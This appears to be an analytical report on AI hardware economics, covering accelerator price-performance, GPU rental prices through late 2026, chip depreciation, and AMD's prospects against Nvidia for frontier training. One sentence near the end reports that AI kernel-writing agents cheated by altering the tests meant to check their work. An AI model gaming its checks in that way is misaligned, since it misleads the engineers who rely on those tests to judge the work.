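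The estimate also depends on which hardware is included and how it is grouped. An older estimate by Epoch AI put the improvement at 30 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who estimate 41 percent, attribute the difference to Epoch AI including many devices that few AI developers use and analysing matrix units separately from ordinary cores. They treat matrix units and ordinary cores as one series because both share the limited space on a chip.

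Most studies also count only the purchase price of the hardware. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, leaves out electricity and cooling. The improvement is smaller when all the costs of ownership are included. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 and a GB300 at $2.31 for a large cloud company. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit precision, so it provides about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar. This comparison understates progress since 2022 because the H100 has become cheaper.

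### Peak speed and training speed

All these rates rest on peak speed, but utilisation in training can be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it rose by only about 8 percent a year per dollar. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it has to perform about 300 operations on every byte to reach its peak 16-bit speed. Large training runs come reasonably close to that peak because they multiply big grids of numbers and use each number many times. A chip generating answers for a few users has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

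Peak speed can also understate progress. Over a recent year, the peak 8-bit speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. That estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

Better software makes a large difference even on the same chip. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation at 16 bits rose from 34 to 54 percent, and the chips trained the model 57 percent faster. The chips companies bought that year were on average only 23 percent better value than those of 2023.

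The benchmark also shows that switching from 16 bits to 8 made the H100 only about 1.5 times as fast in practice. Its peak is twice as high at 8 bits, but utilisation at the end of 2024 was only 39.5 percent.

Chips also lose some speed when more of them run together. In tests with 2,304 H100s, Patel and Nishball recorded 54 percent utilisation at 16 bits for Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta. Meta had reached 41 percent when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s. Older software may explain some of that gap.

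New chips can take months to become useful for training. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the cables linking the chips kept failing. By then, buyers had spent about $53 billion on the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's series counts each chip at full speed from the quarter of its sale, so it shows the gain before developers could have benefited from it in training.

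The same may happen with Rubin, which Nvidia began selling in volume in 2026, after the end of Epoch AI's series. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin accelerator costs $3.57 an hour to own, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300. Rubin is therefore better value only if it is more than 1.9 times as fast as a GB200 and more than 1.5 times as fast as a GB300.

Early inference tests by the cloud company CoreWeave suggest that Rubin produces text more cheaply than the GB200. It cost about two-thirds as much at ordinary speeds and a third as much at high speeds. Nvidia's charts show a tenfold gain, but that is per unit of electricity and compares Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025. CoreWeave's tests used a pre-production machine and did not cover training, so they provide little evidence yet about the cost of a frontier training run.

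### Cheaper computation and growing demand

A developer's compute grows when it spends more or when each dollar buys more:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The leading developers' compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, spending has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year (4 ÷ 1.49) to sustain that pace. If price-performance improves by 66 percent, the top of Epoch AI's interval, spending still has to grow by a factor of 2.4. At 40 percent, the rate that may suit training better, spending has to grow by a factor of nearly 2.9.

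Fourfold annual growth in training compute means two doublings a year. Better chips provide a little over half a doubling, so the rest has to come from higher spending.

Including buildings and electricity slightly raises the required growth in spending, because computation per watt improves more slowly than computation per dollar. If servers are 60 percent of the total and the other costs fall in line with energy use, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.8 a year instead of 2.7.

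The industry as a whole depends less on higher spending. In 2025, buyers spent about $196 billion on the accelerators in Epoch AI's data, 1.6 times as much as in 2024, and each dollar bought 1.9 times as much computing power. The total computing power sold therefore tripled in a year, with better chips contributing more than higher spending. But buyers switched to Blackwell that year. Over a longer period, Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

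At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year and price-performance kept improving by 49 percent a year, its annual spending would pass $2 trillion within four years. With no improvement in price-performance, it would pass $10 trillion.

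## Have accelerators become cheaper to buy or rent?

Faster chips have made computation cheaper, which can happen without the price of any one chip falling. Buyers paid a little less for an H100 in 2025 than in 2023, and the cost of renting one fell much further until late 2025. Rents then rose for most of 2026, for both old and new chips.

### Purchase prices

Epoch AI puts the typical price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. That is a fall of 13 percent in two years, or about 18 percent after inflation.

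Few buyers benefited, because by the end of 2025 most had moved on to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $43,000 for a GB300, two-thirds more than for an H100. A company that always bought Nvidia's latest accelerator therefore paid more per chip each time. Epoch AI assigns each Blackwell chip a single price for the whole period, so its data cannot show whether Nvidia later discounted them.

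AI servers became more expensive in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, memory prices jumped in January, and server makers responded by raising AI server prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned planned purchases, which kept chips off the rental market just as demand was growing.

Further increases are likely in 2027. Nvidia has already revised its prices for that year because of rising costs. The market research firm TrendForce expects the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor, to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The 288 gigabytes of HBM on a GB300 would then cost about $8,500 instead of $3,800. If Nvidia passed on only that difference, the chip's price would rise by about 11 percent.

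Akash Network, a computing marketplace, expects rents for newer chips to rise by 10 to 20 percent in 2027. This forecast comes from a seller and assumes that demand holds up.

### The H100's rent from 2023 to spring 2026

The longest public record of rents comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. Many of the sellers are neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. The table shows two series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the range of the middle half of one-year contract prices. The composite index averages prices across many kinds of rental.

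| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour | Composite H100 index, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | None listed |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $2.79 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | None listed |

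The middle of the contract price range fell from $3.05 per GPU-hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs 70 million GPU-hours, so its rental cost would have risen from about $119 million to $164 million in those last five months. A large cloud company using its own H100s, at an ownership cost of $1.17 an hour, would have paid about $82 million on either date.

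Over the same five months, the composite index barely changed. It gives the largest cloud companies the most weight and relies heavily on posted prices, which, as SemiAnalysis points out, often change only after contract prices do. On-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, had sold out by February, so their posted prices were a poor guide to the market.

### Why measures of rent disagree

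Customers can rent the same chip on several terms. A contract reserves it for months or years, and the customer usually pays part of the money in advance. On-demand rental has no fixed term. Spot rental, strictly defined, is cheaper because the provider can take the chip back at short notice, but some index companies use "spot" for any short-term market price. Analysts also have to choose between advertised prices and the prices customers actually pay.

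In mid-October 2026, two measures of the H100's rental price differed by 79 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 and a median advertised on-demand rate of $3.53. The index gives larger rentals more weight and adjusts extreme values. The median used 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, so a small company with a few expensive chips counted as much as a large one, even if nobody rented from it. For the 70-million-hour example, the difference is $55 million.

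Neither figure is wrong, but they come from different indexes, and rent trends can be read reliably only within one index. A chart that started with $1.70 from the contract survey and ended with $3.53 from the advertised rates would show rents doubling in a year, but much of that rise would come from the switch between measures.

Advertised prices vary widely even within one index. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), compiled for the research company AIMultiple, shows that in early November, on-demand listings for the H200, an H100 with more memory, ranged from $2.09 an hour at a small provider called Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Large clouds charge more partly because their prices include other services and a choice of configurations, and few big customers pay the listed rate.

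### Rents in late 2026

In Sarı's index, the median advertised rate for the H100 rose 16 percent between August and November, from $3.38 to $3.92. The rate for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 28 percent, from $6.22 to $7.99, while the rate for the H200 rose only 3 percent. The providers in the sample change from month to month, so small movements are weak evidence of a trend.

The H100 rate recorded by Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, rose faster, from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The rate moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within those 30 days, so the size of the increase depends considerably on the dates chosen.

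The newest figures are for the B200. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that Ornn's rate rose 40 percent over three months, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis' rose 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62.

| Measure | Date | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised on-demand median (Sarı) | November 2026 | $1.94 | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 |
| Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | 16 October 2026 | – | $2.74 | – | – |
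| Ornn (정) | 7 September 2026 | – | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Ornn (Сизов) | Early December 2026 | – | – | – | $8.92 |
| SemiAnalysis (Сизов) | Early December 2026 | – | – | – | $6.62 |

Silicon Data, a third index company, also reports rising rents. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for every chip in 2025, but had risen 15 to 20 percent since January 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200. By November, the B200's spot rent was 28 percent higher than in May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on 12-month contracts had risen 22 percent, and those on 24-month contracts 14 percent. The smaller rise in longer contracts suggests that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to ease.

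It may already be passing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had handed back some rented chips, and SpaceX, which rents out computing from its data centres in Memphis, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Even the reduced price was higher than every B200 rate in the table, so the cut may reflect SpaceX's high earlier price more than a fall in market rates.

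New US restrictions on Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips have also freed capacity. The head of one neocloud estimated the freed capacity at about one gigawatt, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. Ornn's head of markets saw one small dip in on-demand rents when the rule arrived, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand.

These accounts can all be true. An average across many providers responds slowly when a few sellers cut prices, and brokers hear about unsold servers before cheaper rentals appear in any index. For now, the indices are better evidence about 2026 as a whole, but the brokers' reports are a reason not to assume the autumn's rise will continue into 2027.

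Demand could weaken too. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. Customers used more tokens, but growth in their spending slowed sharply, most of all at the companies that used AI the most. A company that pays more per GPU-hour and earns less per token can keep going only if it gets more tokens from each hour or its investors cover the loss.

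### Why an old chip can gain value

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived. Their reasoning was sound as long as customers could get enough Blackwell chips.

A renter choosing between two chips compares the cost of getting a job done. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits, so for work that suits both, an H100 is worth at most the GB300's rent divided by 2.5:

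highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip ÷ relative speed of the new chip

If GB300s were plentiful, competition would push their rent down towards the cost of owning one, about $2.31 an hour, and nobody would pay more than $0.92 for an H100. When they are scarce, the rent depends on what the customer who gets the last available chip will pay, which can be far above cost. In November 2026 the median advertised rate for the B300, a close relative of the GB300, was $9.32. Dividing that by 2.5, the ratio of $2.31 to $0.92, gives $3.73 for the H100, close to its advertised median of $3.92.

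Once an H100 is installed, its owner does better to rent it out at any price above the running cost than to leave it idle. Its electricity costs only about 13 cents an hour at average US industrial rates. The purchase price matters only when someone decides whether to buy more chips.

Relative speed also depends on the job. SemiAnalysis notes that the large linked Blackwell systems are best for serving very large models, while some training still costs least on H100s. It found that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, some until 2028. AI companies that already had Blackwell systems on order were also renewing their old clusters, so those chips did not return to the market.

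### How fast accelerators lose value

The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, claimed in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips last. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 H100 over six years records $5,000 a year. Spreading it over three years raises the recorded cost to $10,000 a year and lowers reported profit by $5,000 in each of those years.

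정 contrasts the H100's rise in September 2026 with Burry's claim, and quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who called the company's hardware a durable, productive asset in high demand from renters. Huang had an interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis' contract series partly supports him. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value each year, which would leave 37 percent after three years. If rent had fallen at the same rate from early 2023, a one-year H100 contract would have cost about $1.14 an hour in April 2026, but the actual midpoint was $2.40.

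However, high rent in one year does not mean a chip will hold its value over its remaining life. Before the shortage, the H100's contract rent had fallen 44 percent in about two and a half years, which is closer to what Burry would expect. Rents for older chips have kept falling despite the shortage. In Sarı's index, the median on-demand rate for accelerators released before 2020 fell 40 percent, from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

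Limited electricity also makes older chips less attractive. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.5 kilowatts, while a GB300 needs about 2.1 by SemiAnalysis' figures. At November's advertised rental rates, a data centre earns roughly $2.60 for each kilowatt-hour it uses on H100s and $4.50 on the newer chips. An owner who can't get more power therefore has good reason to replace working H100s if newer chips are available.

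Burry's argument was premature at best for the H100, but the shortage has not proved it wrong. If Blackwell and Rubin chips become plentiful, H100 rents could fall below a dollar an hour, and companies that assumed a six-year life would have to write down their chips. Lower rents would help developers who rent chips and hurt those who borrowed to buy them.

### What scarcity means for small developers

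An index price is of little use to a developer who can't find chips at that price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

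Contract terms add to the cost. SemiAnalysis' one-year prices are based on the customer paying 25 percent in advance. The example run uses its 29,000 H100s for only 100 days. If the developer can get them only on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour each, it must pay nearly $600 million instead of $164 million, including about $150 million before the run starts. A large company would use the chips for experiments and customers during the other 265 days, but a small one would have to sublet them.

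Long contracts can be much cheaper per hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the annual revenue that cloud companies earn for each megawatt they rent out:

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years (IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
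| Five years (IREN, Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

The figures in the last column are based on 480 GB300s per megawatt, the ratio SemiAnalysis uses, although the actual hardware varies. Some of the five-year contracts predate the 2026 price rise, so contract length explains only part of the gap.

Long commitments have not always earned a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026, Silicon Data's forward prices for some long contracts were higher than on-demand rental prices because buyers were paying extra to secure chips at all.

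Leading developers can sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at once. They have also been renting on shorter terms to fill gaps, and for that capacity they bid against everyone else. Anthropic, for example, rented $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Lenders also favour large tenants. When a neocloud borrows to buy chips, the lender considers who has promised to rent them. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt carries about 7 percent interest, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which pay for new data centres, now want 15 to 16 percent.

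Repaying a loan over five years takes 24 percent of the purchase price each year at 7 percent interest, and 30 percent at 15 percent. The higher rate raises the annual cost of the same servers by 22 percent, enough to cancel an 18 percent cut in their price. A cloud company can therefore lose the savings from cheaper accelerators if its lenders charge more interest because they doubt that its tenants will pay.

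To keep its customers buying, Nvidia has promised guarantees of up to $118 billion for cloud companies, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The article also reports that at current rents a B200 earns back its price in about nine months. That estimate counts only the chip, not the building, power or interest, and assumes the chip is rented out almost all the time. The quick payback explains why owners with free capacity prefer short rentals while prices are high.

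Small developers stand to gain first if rental prices fall, since they depend on short rentals. Brokers told The Information for its December newsletter *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but no longer needed. A startup paying for idle chips has good reason to rent them out for a few months at less than its own contract price.

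## Can AMD's accelerators train frontier models at a lower price?

On paper, AMD's newest accelerator is slightly faster than Nvidia's, has 50 percent more memory and probably costs less for the same peak speed. But no developer is known to have trained a frontier model on AMD chips. A frontier run needs thousands of accelerators to work together for weeks, and how well they do so depends on the links between chips, the software and how often parts fail. In 2024 AMD was well behind on links and software. It has since caught up on small training jobs, and in 2026 it put its first rack-scale system into production.

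### How a training step moves data between chips

Training repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. The chips divide a batch of text among themselves, calculate how each parameter should change, average those changes across all the chips and update the parameters. The next step can't start until the slowest chip has finished.

If the whole model fitted on one chip, this averaging would be almost the only traffic, but frontier models are too big. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, ten times the memory of an H100. Training also has to store the proposed changes and some running averages, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.4 terabytes, enough to fill 80 H100s.

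Developers therefore split the model as well as the text. In pipeline parallelism, each server holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next server, which creates little traffic. Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications within a layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so in each layer every token's data must go to the chips that hold its experts and back.

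Tensor and expert parallelism need very fast links. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other seven GPUs in its server but only 50 to the rest of the cluster (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024, *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*). Suppose eight H100s share one layer of Llama 3 405B and process 8,192 tokens. The arithmetic for the forward pass takes about 9 milliseconds at a realistic speed. The chips also have to combine results twice, which takes about 2 milliseconds over the fast links but would take about 19 over the cluster network, so they would spend most of their time waiting.

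For this reason, the number of chips that share fast links limits how finely a developer can split a model. DeepSeek's R1 has 256 experts in each layer. Eight GPUs would each hold 32 of them, which leaves less memory for everything else than if 64 GPUs held four each. But if those 64 GPUs sit in eight separate servers, and tokens use the experts evenly, seven-eighths of the deliveries of tokens to experts have to cross the slow network. In a rack of 72 linked GPUs, all the deliveries stay on the fast links.

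Until 2026 AMD's accelerators came in groups of eight, and the links within each group were less flexible than Nvidia's. Nvidia connects its GPUs through switches, so any two can communicate at full speed. AMD ran a separate 64-gigabyte link between each pair. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, give the bandwidth available to each MI300X when *n* chips work together:

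bandwidth per GPU = (*n* − 1) × 64 gigabytes a second

When eight AMD chips communicate with one another, each gets 448 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, almost the same as an H100. When only two communicate, each gets 64 gigabytes a second, about a seventh of what it would be with two H100s. A developer whose training code splits layers between two or four GPUs would have to redesign it for AMD.

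### Software and reliability

Most AI researchers write their code in PyTorch, a free software library. PyTorch runs each operation by calling a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's kernels and programming tools are part of CUDA, a platform the company has been building since 2007. AMD's equivalent is ROCm.

A developer can move most PyTorch code from Nvidia to AMD unchanged. But an operation without a well-tuned AMD kernel will run slowly or crash, and the developer has to rewrite any custom kernels. People in the industry call this obstacle the CUDA moat. It sustains itself because users find and report faults mainly on the chips they already use.

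Switching to AMD's chips costs no less for a small training run than for a large one. If the chips reduced the cost of a $164 million run by 18 percent, the developer would save about $30 million, enough to pay a team of specialists. The same percentage saved on a $1 million run would be $180,000, which would not pay for one engineer for a year.

Hardware also fails often during large runs. If each accelerator failed only once in five years, a run on 29,000 of them would lose one about every 90 minutes. Since all the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole run. Developers regularly save the training state so they can restart from the last copy, and they keep spare machines ready. A new type of chip with twice the failure rate would double the number of restarts, and utilisation would fall.

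### SemiAnalysis' tests of the MI300X in 2024

AMD released the MI300X in late 2023 to compete with Nvidia's H100. Its specifications were better in almost every respect, including 16-bit speed (1,307 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion) and memory (192 gigabytes against 80). It was also cheaper. For a cluster of 16,000 chips, less expensive networking accounted for nearly 40 percent of the saving over Nvidia's H200.

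Patel and colleagues spent five months testing whether developers would get that performance. They timed single matrix multiplications, using sizes from the training of Meta's Llama 70B. They also trained four models on a server with eight GPUs: a GPT with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a four-layer piece of Llama 3 70B. Finally, they trained on two linked servers and measured how fast up to 32 GPUs could exchange data.

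In the multiplication tests, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 47 percent of its peak. The H100 reached 720 trillion, or 73 percent of its peak. The AMD chip was 14 percent slower, even though its peak speed is almost a third higher. At 8 bits, it was 22 percent slower.

AMD's performance relative to Nvidia's worsened as more chips were used. Across two servers, Nvidia's H100 trained models 10 to 25 percent faster than AMD's MI300X. When 32 GPUs averaged their results, the MI300X cluster ran at half the speed of Nvidia's for the message sizes used in real training. Other kinds of data exchange between GPUs were two to four times slower on the MI300X cluster.

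Much of the problem was software. For a couple of months in 2024, AMD's standard kernel for attention, a core part of every language model, ran at less than 2 percent of the chip's peak speed. Nobody at AMD noticed until users filed a bug report. AMD fixed another attention fault internally in May, but users didn't get the fix until October. On Mistral 7B, which uses a less common form of attention, Nvidia's chips were more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X running AMD's public software.

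The testers needed a special software package to get reasonable speeds from AMD's chips. A senior AMD engineer had assembled it by hand, and it took about five hours to build. They could install Nvidia's software with a single line of code. AMD's team for communication between GPUs had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while Nvidia's equivalent team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s.

Patel and colleagues concluded that the MI300X cost less to own but gave worse value for training with AMD's public software. Just before they published, AMD sent them an experimental version of the software, with which the MI300X beat both the H100 and the H200 on the two Llama models at 16-bit precision. The hardware could evidently do more than the public software allowed. But they expected the improvements to take another three to six months to reach the public version, by which time Nvidia would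 be selling Blackwell.

These results are now out of date. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called SemiAnalysis soon after the article appeared and has since adopted many of its suggestions. In April 2025, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported that AMD was working with much greater urgency. SemiAnalysis originally thought AMD had no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but in July 2026 *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) said it had a great chance, provided it could build its new racks reliably and give its programmers enough GPUs to test on.

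### AMD's training results since 2025

SemiAnalysis suggested, among other things, that AMD enter MLPerf Training, a public benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. AMD did so for the first time in June 2025, with a fine-tuning test on Llama 2 70B. The test uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* suggested that this put AMD one generation behind Nvidia.

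In November 2025, AMD submitted MLPerf Training results for its next generation of accelerators, the MI350X and MI355X, and added a pre-training test (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*). That test used Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the largest Llama model.

By June 2026 the MI355X was 3.5 times as fast on the fine-tuning test as the MI300X had been a year earlier. In *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), AMD's engineers report a difference of about 5 percent between eight MI355Xs and eight of Nvidia's B200s on both language tests. Ten other companies also submitted results on AMD hardware, and AMD says in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) that their results on the two language tests were within 6 percent of its own.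 That is progress from 2024, when ordinary users could not get close to the speeds AMD's engineers achieved.

Some of the gain came from training in a faster 4-bit format. Llama 3.1 8B trained at 4 bits throughout, but Llama 2 70B did not reach the required quality that way, so AMD's engineers switched it to 8 bits partway through. A chip's advertised 4-bit speed is therefore an unreliable guide to how fast it will train a large model.

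AMD's best language results came from single servers, where the slow links between machines don't matter. Its largest entry in June 2026 used 512 MI300Xs at Oracle to train the image generator FLUX.1. That matched the number of chips in the largest entry on the same test, but Nvidia's biggest language runs used 16 times as many. According to NVIDIA (2026), 8,192 GB300s trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 2.02 minutes. AMD did not enter that test.

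Even Nvidia's systems lose efficiency at this size. The cloud company CoreWeave completed the DeepSeek test in 5.54 minutes with 2,048 GPUs and in 2.02 minutes with 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast, although CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling. Such a short test is also little evidence of reliability over weeks.

Matching the B200 is no longer enough to compete for the largest training runs, because Nvidia now has faster systems. In the November 2026 MLPerf Training round, its new Vera Rubin racks were up to twice as fast as the GB300 generation, according to NVIDIA (2026). Nvidia was also the only chip maker with results on every test, according to its blog post *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Its largest entry used 10,240 GPUs, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026).

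The best evidence from a complete training run is ZAYA1, a language model that the American company Zyphra trained entirely on MI300Xs with AMD network cards, in a project with AMD and IBM. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active for each token, and it trained on about 14 trillion tokens. Anthony and colleagues found it comparable to open models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. They concluded that AMD's hardware and software were "mature and optimized enough for competitive large-scale pretraining".

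ZAYA1's pre-training took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of six, roughly 1/1,500 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The model was also small enough to fit on one GPU, so for most of the run each GPU held a full copy and only had to share its updates with the others. ZAYA1 therefore did not test splitting a model finely across many GPUs, which a frontier model needs.

Zyphra's engineers had to do a good deal of work that Nvidia customers can usually skip. They tested many matrix sizes to find ones that ran well on the MI300X, then chose the model's dimensions to match. They also wrote their own kernels for several operations and built tools to recover from hardware failures. The later *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) adds evidence from fine-tuning and training on long texts, but leaves much larger models on AMD hardware to future work.

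### The MI455X and the Helios rack

In July 2026, AMD launched Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X accelerators that competes with Nvidia's racks. Twelve switches connect every GPU to every other. Each GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second over these links, four times as much as an H100, and can exchange data at that speed with 71 others instead of seven. This removes the biggest hardware obstacle to frontier training on AMD chips.

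| | AMD MI455X and Helios | Nvidia Rubin and Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 72 | 72 |
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip | 20 × 10^15 operations a second | 17.5 × 10^15 |
| Peak 4-bit speed per chip | About 40 × 10^15 | About 35 × 10^15 |
| Memory per chip | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 23.3 TB a second | 22 TB a second |
| Peak 8-bit speed per rack | 1.44 × 10^18 operations a second | 1.26 × 10^18 |
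| Memory per rack | 31 TB | 21 TB |

These are the manufacturers' peak figures, taken from AMD (2026) and Shan and colleagues. In 2024 AMD's lead in peak speed was 32 percent, but it disappeared in use. The lead is now only 14 percent, even though the MI455X contains more processor silicon than any other accelerator on sale. Shan and colleagues attribute the small lead to Nvidia's better chip design, but they still expect the standard MI455X to be competitive with Vera Rubin.

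The extra memory is probably more useful for training. The 400-billion-parameter model that fills 80 H100s would fit in 15 MI455Xs, compared with 23 Rubins, so developers could split it across fewer chips and lose less time to communication. But memory is expensive and scarce. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AMD added the MI450X, a version with less memory and the same throughput.

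Helios is a first attempt and has the problems of one. Shan and colleagues reported in July that AMD was producing the racks slowly and struggling to make the connections at the back reliable. The design uses the kind of loose internal cables that caused serious problems in Nvidia's first racks and that Nvidia has since removed from Vera Rubin. AMD's signals are also too weak for some of the distances inside the rack, so up to 85 percent of the links need extra chips to restore the signal. Each rack needs more than 550 of these chips, which add cost, use power and make assembly harder.

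The software needs more work too. The MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's programmers must rewrite and retest many kernels. In mid-July, PyTorch's support for the new chip was still inactive in every released version, and some of the most valuable kernels had not been written. Nvidia has an easier task because Rubin's instructions are very similar to Blackwell's.

AI coding tools may help AMD catch up. According to Shan and colleagues, Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. AMD has its own agent for writing kernels, which in one case made a whole workload about 22 percent faster. The agents have also cheated, for instance by altering the tests meant to check their work, so AMD's engineers have had to build safeguards. Most recent improvements in AMD's software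 are for inference, but the same tools can write kernels for training. If they keep improving, Nvidia's CUDA software will be less of an advantage, and AMD's ability to compete will depend more on the links between chips and on manufacturing.

### Whether Helios would be cheaper

A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026). That is roughly $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack. Vera Rubin has no published price, so the two can't be compared directly, but estimates of ownership costs allow an indirect comparison.

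Epoch AI counts 24 percent of a server's price as a cost each year, which comes to $1.90 to $2.09 an hour for each accelerator in Helios. If servers make up 60 percent of the total cost, as in Epoch AI's model data centre, owning and running an MI455X costs $3.17 to $3.49 an hour. Ibarra and colleagues' estimate for Rubin is $3.57. The MI455X's peak 8-bit speed is also 14 percent higher than Rubin's, so each unit of peak computation would cost 15 to 22 percent less.

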